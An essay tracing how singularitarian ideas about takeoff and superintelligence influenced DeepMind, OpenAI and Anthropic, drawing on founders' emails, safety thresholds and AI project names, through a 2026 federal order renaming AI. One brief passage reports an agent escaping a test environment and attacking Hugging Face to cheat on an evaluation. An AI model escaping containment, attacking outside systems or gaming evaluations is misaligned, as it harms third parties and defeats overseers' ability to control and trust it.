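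Some accounts wrongly describe Jaan Tallinn, who helped fund the Singularity Institute that winter, as one of DeepMind's original backers. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund joined the second and third rounds, not the first, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was such a contrarian bet. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. An investor could have reasoned this way without any opinion about takeoff, so Thiel's investment doesn't show that he or the founders expected a sudden one.

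In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg traced his forecast for AGI to reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001. Kurzweil, however, expected a gradual transition. Legg had discussed the speed of AI progress in a 2011 question-and-answer exchange on LessWrong. He thought the people who understood a human-level AI would probably be the ones to scale it well beyond human level, after which it might improve itself. He thought this self-improvement could happen very fast or diminishing returns could make it impossible, and that nobody knew which.

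Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a world with a single decision-making power at the top, offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build superintelligence. Mallaby compares the plan to the Manhattan Project and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about a gifted boy whom the military trains to fight aliens. Hassabis identifies strongly with its hero, so the novel may have influenced the plan as much as anything he heard at a Summit.

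Mallaby's account depends heavily on recent memories. He talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist and may be inclined to play down the people he associated with while raising money. There is good evidence that both Hassabis and Legg had contact with futurist and singularitarian communities. Only Legg has acknowledged being influenced, and the influence was on his view of when AGI would arrive, not how suddenly it would improve.

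### What Altman wrote before OpenAI existed

Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, published two blog posts on superhuman machine intelligence in early 2015, before he had an AI company to promote. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), he called such intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thought progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", though he said it might also be so gradual that people barely noticed.

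Altman described progress as a "double exponential", because programs, computers and self-improving software would all improve exponentially. But multiplying exponentials together only gives a faster exponential. If programs and computers each become twice as good every two years, the combination doubles every year. The curve goes vertical only if the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, as it did in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. Altman reached the singularitarians' conclusion without the premise it needs, so he may have taken the conclusion from his reading.

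Altman proposed regulation in *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015). Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, submit code for outside review, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He doubted that such rules would prevent anything but accidental errors, because people would be the weak link, and referred readers to the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments". In Yudkowsky's well-known 2002 versions, he played an AI and tried to persuade another person to release it. Altman could also have read about confining an AI in Bostrom's book.

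Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, with special thanks to Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. Another was Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded. Muehlhauser therefore read Altman's argument a few months before Altman proposed a laboratory to Elon Musk. The acknowledgment was written at the time, so it is better evidence than most later recollections.

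The posts also show other influences. Altman had studied in Stanford's AI laboratory, where his adviser told him that brain research suggested there might be only one algorithm to find. He was impressed that neural networks could caption complicated photographs and that programs had learned to beat people at video games using only the screen and controls. These results didn't come from the singularitarians, whose best-known designer had rejected neural networks.

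### The emails in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these with others that OpenAI itself published. The emails are better evidence of motive than anything the founders said at the trial, but each side had reason to choose emails that helped it, and many names and passages are blacked out. OpenAI (2024) titled one selection *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which was the company's argument in the case.

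On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with the technology belonging to the world through a non-profit. A month later, he defined the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

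Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after DeepMind turned down an offer from Musk. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Ten years later he testified that OpenAI essentially came about because of a discussion with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Musk also said that Google had all the money, computers and talent, with no counterbalance. He had an interest in this version because he was suing OpenAI, and the court dismissed his claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But his 2016 emails support his account of the rivalry.

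If the Summit helped DeepMind find its first investor, the online communities may have influenced OpenAI indirectly, by helping to fund the rival that alarmed its founders. This influence matters less if DeepMind would have found another investor anyway.

The clearest trace of the mailing lists' vocabulary dates from 2 January 2016, when a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. The correspondent also sent him *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with LessWrong readers. The essay mocks the idea that people would "use" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave, and argues that any usable control over the first one would already be a victory.

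Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Forty-eight minutes later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the essay "is concerned with a hard takeoff scenario". He accepted its argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that the company did not have to share the science. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

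Sutskever didn't define "hard takeoff", so he presumably expected the others to know it. He treated it as a possibility to plan for and gave no probability. The exchange still matters because the company had presented openness as a safety measure. Brockman told *Wired* that March that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. This works only if no system pulls far ahead of the rest, and Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in 2008 about whether one would. Sutskever also favoured openness in the short term because it helped with recruitment.

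By July 2017, deep learning had given Sutskever his own reason to expect a sudden advance. He argued that five years of results had shown neural networks to be "right all along" once hardware was fast enough, and he expected hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. In as little as four years, he wrote, an overnight experiment would use so much computing power that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He allowed another two to four years to find that algorithm. In this scenario people make the discovery, and the machine does not have to improve itself first. Someone who had never heard of seed AI could have reached the same view from the research results alone.

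Brockman also describes coming to the field because of its results. In *My path to OpenAI*, he recalls that after leaving the payments company Stripe, he was drawn by the growing excitement about deep learning but wanted to be sure that things were "really working" before joining.

### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the message.

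It is the most direct acknowledgement any laboratory founder has given, but there are reasons to treat it with caution. By 2023 Yudkowsky was one of the best-known opponents of building AGI, so calling him its greatest promoter was partly a taunt. Altman was writing more than seven years after OpenAI's founding and did not say how Yudkowsky had been critical to it. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met. Yudkowsky's name does not appear in the published emails from May 2015 to August 2017.

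Altman's 2015 posts, however, make an indirect influence easy to believe. At the time, he acknowledged both Bostrom, whose book drew on Yudkowsky's work, and Muehlhauser, who ran the institute where Yudkowsky did his research. The evidence for OpenAI consists of early contact, an early acknowledgement of Bostrom, a late one of Yudkowsky, and the founders' own use of the term "hard takeoff". OpenAI is the best-documented of the three laboratories, partly because its founders went to court.

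OpenAI was quieter about superintelligence in public, though its founders wrote to one another about it. The company's official blog did not use the word "superintelligence" between 2015 and 2022, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence*.

### Anthropic's contacts and its stated reasons

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn, a donor to the Singularity Institute, led Anthropic's first funding round that May, so he had a larger role at its beginning than at DeepMind's.

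Anthropic's founders also had closer personal ties to people who had argued about takeoff. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniela later co-founded Anthropic with her brother. Karnofsky had read the drafts of Altman's 2015 posts, but he had also published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong in 2012. Christiano became the leading advocate of a slow takeoff. Amodei's contacts therefore exposed him to both the case for hard takeoff and the objections to it.

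Anthropic's founders have mostly explained their expectations by pointing to experiments. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), the company said some of its staff had noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter, and guessed from this that computing power was the most important ingredient. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that he first saw this in 2014 while working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, where bigger networks with more data kept doing better.

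In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei used "the Singularity" for the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, and rejected it because of physical and practical limits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes progress as very fast, saying that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

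These explanations suit a company that sells AI and wants people to see it as powerful but manageable, though Amodei's account of Baidu fits the dates of his career. There is strong evidence that Anthropic's founders had contact with the online communities, but they credit a different influence. Where their ideas about self-improvement resemble the older ones, the resemblance may reflect common acquaintances but doesn't establish influence.

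### Where the assumption appears in laboratory policy

The laboratories' plans are evidence of another kind, because they often make sense only if takeoff has a particular speed. OpenAI stated a preference in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), writing that many of its staff thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and take off slowly. The two can seem to conflict, but the argument goes like this:

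1. The supply of computing power grows every year.
2. If AGI arrives late, there will be a great deal of hardware for it to expand into at once.
3. If it arrives early, hardware will be scarce and the takeoff will be slower.
4. A slower takeoff gives people more time to test safety methods and adapt.

The second step is an old idea. Yudkowsky described an AI expanding into spare hardware in 1998, and Bostrom listed the same possibility in 2014. The conclusion suits a company that wants to build AGI soon, but it is weaker if that company also buys as many chips as it can. Altman had shared a draft with Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who published his remarks as *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* (Soares, 2023). MIRI's leaders therefore had direct access to Altman's thinking in 2023, as in 2015, though he did not have to take their advice.

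OpenAI's plan to have AI do alignment research also depended on takeoff speed. In July 2023 the company announced a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which could then help align more powerful systems. This plan works only if AI stays useful but controllable for long enough. If AI went from below human ability to far above it in a hundred hours, the automated researcher would have only that long to do its work. The plan addresses the problem singularitarians raised, but assumes a takeoff closer to the one Christiano described.

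Early-warning thresholds rely on a similar assumption. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI set the first threshold at AI that helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would as an assistant. The second is full automation of AI research. One sign would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks instead of twenty) and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 had thresholds for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and for AI that could dramatically speed up progress. Google DeepMind adopted comparable thresholds.

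Solomonoff described milestones of this kind in 1985, but a company could also come up with them by asking what would make its other safety rules obsolete. A test that takes several months is too slow to detect a takeoff that takes days. Tests of ability could give earlier warning if AI becomes a fairly good researcher before a superhuman one. Thresholds would be of little use against Vinge's hard takeoff, which has no obvious precursors.

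It is easier to find in the founders' letters the expectation that the first laboratory to succeed will gain a lasting lead. Altman wrote in 2015 that what happened with the first superhuman machine intelligence would be very important. Two years later, during negotiations over control of OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in an email that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). According to notes of a conversation that August, their one non-negotiable demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control if the company created AGI. People who expected several equally capable AGIs would have had less reason to insist on this.

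Companies can also use similar language for commercial reasons. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Self-improving AI could create such a lead, but so could money, chips and customers, and a company raising billions has a reason to say that latecomers will lose. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Altman wrote that a proposal would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded, benefits that an executive in almost any industry could have listed.

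### "The takeoff has started"

In June 2025, Altman used the old vocabulary to describe the present, writing in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) reported that people hotly debated the claim on social media.

His evidence was that AI was already helping people do AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", acknowledging that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. If AI allowed researchers to do a decade's work in a year or a month, he wrote, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. He also described slower loops, such as robots building more robots and profits from AI paying for more data centres.

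Most of Altman's essay describes a soft takeoff. The singularity "happens bit by bit", people get used to each new wonder, and in the 2030s they still love their families and swim in lakes. Altman wrote that progress always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, "but it's one smooth curve". An exponential curve does look this way, but it does so from every point, so its shape can't show when a takeoff starts. Altman instead used the application of AI to AI research as the sign. That standard is so loose that the takeoff might have started decades ago, when engineers began using computers to design computers.

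The term "event horizon" has also changed meaning. Vinge used a black hole as a metaphor for the failure of prediction, but Altman said humanity was already past the event horizon and then predicted what would come next, with dates. He seems to have meant that there was no way back, and the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman reads him the same way.

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, traces Altman's phrase to Vinge and Good and disputes that any threshold has been crossed. He accepts that AI systems can improve parts of the machinery by which they learn, but argues that this falls far short of a process that sustains itself without people. He compares it to the attempt to create life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but cannot get them to sustain one another. The comparison explains the difference well, but it is weak evidence about AI, because engineers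 can use each improvement in their next system even if the process still depends on them. Klainerman also attributes recursive self-improvement to Vinge's 1983 piece, which did not mention it.

Altman went further in July 2026, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. A few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Musk also declared that the Singularity had arrived, in reply to a post about recent advances that included the incident. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it and OpenAI was able to shut it down. He thought a real singularity would require AI that set its own goals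 and could sustain itself. Vinge's definition includes neither condition, and an AI could meet both without being more intelligent than a person.

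## What the names of AI projects show

Altman and Musk's vocabulary also appears in the names of companies, research teams and, since September 2026, a US government policy. Names are easy to find and date, but they are weaker evidence than emails or blog posts. Founders choose names partly to attract staff and investors, and "superintelligence" has been in newspapers long enough that a founder could choose it without having heard of the Extropians.

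### A way of grading names

The table below grades names on two criteria. The first is whether the person who chose the name explained it, at about the time of choosing it, by an idea these communities had developed. The second is whether that person had already had contact with the communities or their texts. A name is graded strong if it meets both criteria, moderate if it meets only one, and weak if the namer merely used the same word. Grok, which shares no vocabulary with the communities, is included for contrast and has no grade.

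| Name | Explained by one of their ideas? | Known earlier contact? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (2000) | Yes, bringing about the Singularity | Yes | Strong |
| Friendly AI (by 2001) | Yes, benevolence that survives self-improvement | Yes | Strong |
| AGI, as a book title (about 2002) | No, as the opposite of narrow AI | Yes | Moderate |
| Recursion Pharmaceuticals (2013) | No, as repeated rounds of experiments | None known | Weak |
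| SingularityNET (2017) | Not clearly | Yes | Moderate |
| Superalignment (2023) | Yes, controlling AI far beyond AGI | Yes | Strong |
| Safe Superintelligence Inc. (2024) | Yes, making superintelligence safe | Yes | Strong |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs (2025) | Partly, AI that improves itself | None known | Moderate |
| Ricursive Intelligence (2025) | Yes, AI that improves its own chips | None known | Moderate |
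| "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (2026) | No, as a better advertisement | None known | Weak |
| SpaceXSI (2026) | Yes, with a picture of Bostrom's book | Yes | Strong |
| Grok (2023) | No, from science fiction | Yes | None |

A strong grade means that a name is firmly connected to the older ideas. It doesn't mean that the person who chose the name expected a hard takeoff, or even chose it because of those ideas. SpaceXSI, for example, gets a strong grade although Musk adopted the name because of a presidential order.

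### Names the communities chose for themselves

Yudkowsky explained the names "Singularity Institute", "seed AI" and "Friendly AI" at length, so their origins are undisputed. None of the names specifies how fast a takeoff would be. "Seed AI" comes closest because it describes something small that grows by itself, but that growth could be slow.

"Friendly AI" was used as a technical term for about fifteen years. From around 2014, researchers at the Institute increasingly wrote about "alignment" instead, a word the computer scientist Stuart Russell had used for the problem of giving machines the right values. The newer word was easier for academics to use and has no obvious connection with the Singularity, so it doesn't show that the Singularity Institute helped to define the problem many alignment researchers now work on.

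### The two coinages of "AGI"

Mark Gubrud, then a physics student at the University of Maryland, used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He defined its advanced form as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. He was worried about arms races and wanted a term to distinguish such systems from the expert systems and other specialised programs of the time.

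Gubrud presented the paper at a conference of the Foresight Institute, whose members overlapped with the Extropians. So he had contact with the communities, but hardly anyone took up his term.

The term "Artificial General Intelligence" spread after it was coined a second time. Ben Goertzel recalled in 2011 that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on attempts to build AI with broad abilities at human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which they knew would annoy everybody else in the field. Goertzel asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him at WebMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel wasn't enthusiastic but used it anyway. He learned of Gubrud's earlier paper only some years later.

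The book came out in 2007 and included Yudkowsky's 2002 paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* as a chapter. That is good evidence of contact, but the idea in the name came from elsewhere. Legg and Goertzel wanted to contrast general AI with narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task. Researchers had been drawing similar contrasts for decades. Newell and Simon, for example, wrote about "general intelligent action" in 1976.

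The term "AGI" implies nothing about what happens after someone builds such a system. This may have helped the term spread, since researchers could use it without accepting Good's argument or the idea of the Singularity. It also gave people arguing about takeoff a convenient name for its starting point.

### Templeton's "Takeoff" and the renaming of the Institute

By 2008 some people who took the Singularity seriously had grown tired of the word. Brad Templeton, an Internet entrepreneur who chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticized it in a blog post, *Better word than "singularity"*. He had advised Kurzweil against promoting the term in his 2005 book. Templeton argued that the word conveyed nothing to people without mathematical training, and that those with it would know the ordinary meaning and find that it didn't fit, because Vinge's singularity was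 neither a discontinuity at a point nor a curve going to infinity.

He proposed "The Takeoff", writing that people know what a takeoff is and that the metaphor of leaving the ground with a sudden acceleration was close to what he wanted to express. He added that the term was "already in use", since students of the subject regularly spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. His proposal is therefore evidence that the terms were established among enthusiasts by 2008, but it is unlikely to explain why they spread further.

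Replacing "singularity" with "takeoff" would also have changed the claim. In the comments, Templeton explained that a singularity was a future nobody could understand even if someone explained it fully. He thought a hunter-gatherer could get an education and function in modern society, but a *Homo erectus* could not. "Takeoff" instead describes the speed of change, which is a separate matter because people could understand a sudden change or fail to understand one that took a century.

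One reader, Andreas Ehn, objected that the mathematical meaning might be right. He gave the same doubling argument that Yudkowsky had posted in 1996 and dropped in 1998, including the figure of four years. He added that it assumed no physical limits, which he called a big assumption. Ehn didn't mention Yudkowsky and may have worked out the argument himself.

The Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in January 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser, its executive director, said the Institute had agreed to the change when Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit the month before, so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. That agreement is enough to explain the new name, so the change isn't a sign that the staff had stopped believing in an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky published *Intelligence Explosion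 Microeconomics* under the Institute's new name that year.

An organisation's name is a poor guide to whether it argued for a sudden takeoff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation most closely associated with that argument, dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013, while Singularity University, which kept the word, mainly taught executives and entrepreneurs about new technologies.

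### SingularityNET and OpenAI's Superalignment team

Goertzel also kept the word "singularity" when he and colleagues founded SingularityNET in 2017, a marketplace where AI programs can buy and sell services using a cryptocurrency. He had been director of research at the Singularity Institute and had spoken at its Summits, so the moderate grade is probably too low. But the design is nearly the opposite of a seed AI, because Goertzel hoped that general intelligence would emerge from a network with many owners. That is closer to Hanson's side of the 2008 debate than to Yudkowsky's.

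The best example of a name connected to takeoff is "Superalignment", the team that Sutskever and Leike led at OpenAI. In the July 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it wrote about superintelligence instead of AGI to stress a much higher level of ability. OpenAI was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, so it chose to aim at the harder target. This is an argument about speed, because if people could count on years between human-level AI and superintelligence, they could align the first and worry about the second later. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned.

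### Companies named for superintelligence and recursion

A month after leaving, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They described safe superintelligence as "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap". They set out to solve the problem Yudkowsky wrote about in *Creating Friendly AI*. Sutskever had been using the term "hard takeoff" in emails since at least January 2016.

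The name also committed the company to an unusual plan to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This plan suits someone who expects the important change to come in one step. The company kept its name, but by November 2025 Sutskever was less sure of the plan. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it.

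Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. Gross joined it that summer, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, so Zuckerberg could have taken the word "superintelligence" from a competitor rather than from the mailing lists. Soon afterwards he wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now, and that superintelligence was in sight. The Indian Express quotes his plan to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone", which he contrasted with directing superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. He described something closer to a very good assistant than to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which might take control from everyone.

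Microsoft uses the word in another sense. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team to build "humanist superintelligence", which he said would stay within limits and work on particular problems. By then two of the largest technology companies had superintelligence teams, and neither had explained the name by referring to a sudden takeoff.

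Some companies are named for recursion, which is the mechanism instead of the result. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had used AI to design chips at Google, launched Ricursive Intelligence in December 2025. They want AI to design better chips, which would run better AI, which would design the next chips. I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, but the founders could have arrived at it from their own research. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, chose a more explicit name for his company, Recursive Superintelligence, which is trying to automate the improvement of AI. The word "recursive" indicates how a founder expects progress to happen, but not how quickly. Each round could take an hour or a year, and with chips a year is more likely.

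The word isn't a reliable sign even of the mechanism. Recursion Pharmaceuticals, founded in 2013, uses AI to look for drugs, and its name refers to repeated rounds of experiment and prediction. One of its founders, Blake Borgeson, later became a MIRI donor and board member, but this known contact came after the company was named, so it isn't evidence of where the name came from.

### Names from science fiction and myth

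Musk's AI company called its chatbot Grok, a Martian word for complete understanding in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961). The company also said it had modelled the chatbot on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Musk named the product after a novel even though he was familiar with the hard-takeoff argument, having publicly recommended Bostrom's book and read Sutskever's email about hard takeoff.

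The name of his company's supercomputer in Memphis, Colossus, is harder to interpret. Colossus is a defence computer that takes over the world in a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones and a film based on it. British codebreakers, including I. J. Good, used machines called Colossus during the Second World War. The name could also just mean something very large.

Google says that "Gemini", the name of its main family of models, is Latin for twins and refers to the merger of its two AI laboratories, one of them DeepMind. It also had NASA's Project Gemini in mind. Without this explanation, someone could have invented a deeper meaning. Meta's data centre Prometheus is named after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, whom writers used as a symbol of dangerous technology long before anyone worried about AI.

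### The US order to say "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence within the executive branch. The White House published the order as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and Hindustan Times reproduced the full text. Federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, and must not "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. They don't have to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents.

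Trump's stated reason is that current systems far exceed what people imagined when the field got its name. He wrote that they do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. The order mentions the American scientists who named artificial intelligence, but not Bostrom, Good, Vinge or anyone else who wrote about superintelligence, and it doesn't refer to self-improvement or a takeoff.

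The events before the order also suggest that the name was promotional. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Trump had introduced the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Someone borrowing Bostrom's concept would have had no reason to offer "superior intelligence" as an option. According to Hindustan Times, the aim was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, at a time when 73% of people in one poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

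One of Trump's remarks does resemble the older argument. He told the United Nations that "whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence, wins", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Bostrom also thought the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage. But presidents talked about winning races in space and nuclear weapons long before Bostrom made that argument, and Trump didn't explain how superintelligence would bring victory.

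### A definition that includes a film recommender

Under the order, "Super Intelligence" for now has the same legal meaning that "artificial intelligence" had before. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the existing law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A program that suggests films would qualify, even though Bostrom uses "superintelligence" only for systems that outdo the best human brains.

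The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition that reflected the abilities described in the order. He also had to assess whether the new definition should expand or replace the one in existing law. No proposal had become public by 6 December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be published, and that only Congress can change the definition in the law.

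A law that used the word "superintelligence" without defining it could now refer to a film recommender or to something far more powerful. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants Congress to ban superintelligence, means the latter. According to Giella, Representative Ted Lieu of California said that Congress would reserve the term for a large language model that is near or has reached "the high bar of super intelligence".

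### California's order and the response in Washington

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a counter-order the next day. It requires state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it, according to Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*. He added that a new name "cannot distract a person of normal intelligence" from the failure to deal with the technology's risks. The same day, he signed laws to protect workers from AI risks, including job losses and surveillance, according to AP's *California governor Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Newsom objected to the federal government's inaction and took no position on how close superintelligence might be.

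Federal agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. Giella found that the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but six of the twelve projects listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. The White House web page headed *Lead the World in SI* credits Trump with a national "SI strategy".

Republican politicians have been slower to adopt the new terminology. Only about one in twelve of their online posts about AI had used it since the order, according to a Washington Post analysis reported by IBTimes UK. During several hours of panels at the Federal Reserve, participants said "AI" 141 times and "SI" or "super intelligence" 25 times. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY". But Arnold & Porter noted that he named no penalty and that the order places no duties on private companies.

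He has since tried to extend the rule to some of them. In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, would soon make the term mandatory. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

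### Which companies followed

Musk was the most prominent executive to adopt the term. On 4 October he wrote, "No more AI. SI. It's better," added, "It always was," and posted the cover of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. When someone asked whether SpaceXAI, his AI company, would become SpaceXSI, he said it would. IBTimes Australia reported these posts in *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename a Company* and noted that no filing had yet confirmed the change. Later that month the company's official X account became SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*. It had been called SpaceXAI only since July.

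The book cover shows that Musk connected the president's phrase with Bostrom's concept, but not that Trump did. That connection wasn't the reason for the new name, which Frank (2026), in *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI*, attributed to Trump's request that technology companies drop "artificial intelligence". The name would have been quite good evidence of Bostrom's influence if Musk had chosen it in 2016, but in October 2026 it is better evidence of Trump's influence.

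Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that people should now call data centres "superintelligence factories", The Indian Express reported. On the day of the order, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is separate from the order, although Stanciuc described their signatures as part of the order. It contains voluntary commitments on safety controls and audits, and signing it did not commit their companies to using the new vocabulary. Steven Levy of *Wired* called the term a loyalty test, and predicted that executives would do the minimum to avoid annoying the president until the next administration dropped the term.

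### Evidence that names change anything

The federal order produced something close to an experiment. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. IBTimes UK compared the responses from 19 October to 1 November with the previous round:

| Uses the technology? | Previous survey | 19 October to 1 November |
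|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

Nearly all of the rise in "do not know" answers was matched by a fall in "no" answers, as one would expect if some businesses that don't use AI were no longer sure what the question meant. But the published data don't show when the wording changed or whether the two rounds are comparable, and the bureau hasn't explained the rise. Even if the new name caused it, the name confused businesses rather than making them more likely to think they had a superintelligence.

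Controlled experiments give somewhat better evidence about perceptions. In a 2022 study, the psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues described automated decision systems to participants using different names, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The name affected how complex people thought a system was and, in some cases, how much they trusted it. The researchers didn't test the name "superintelligence" or ask participants how soon they expected superintelligence to arrive.

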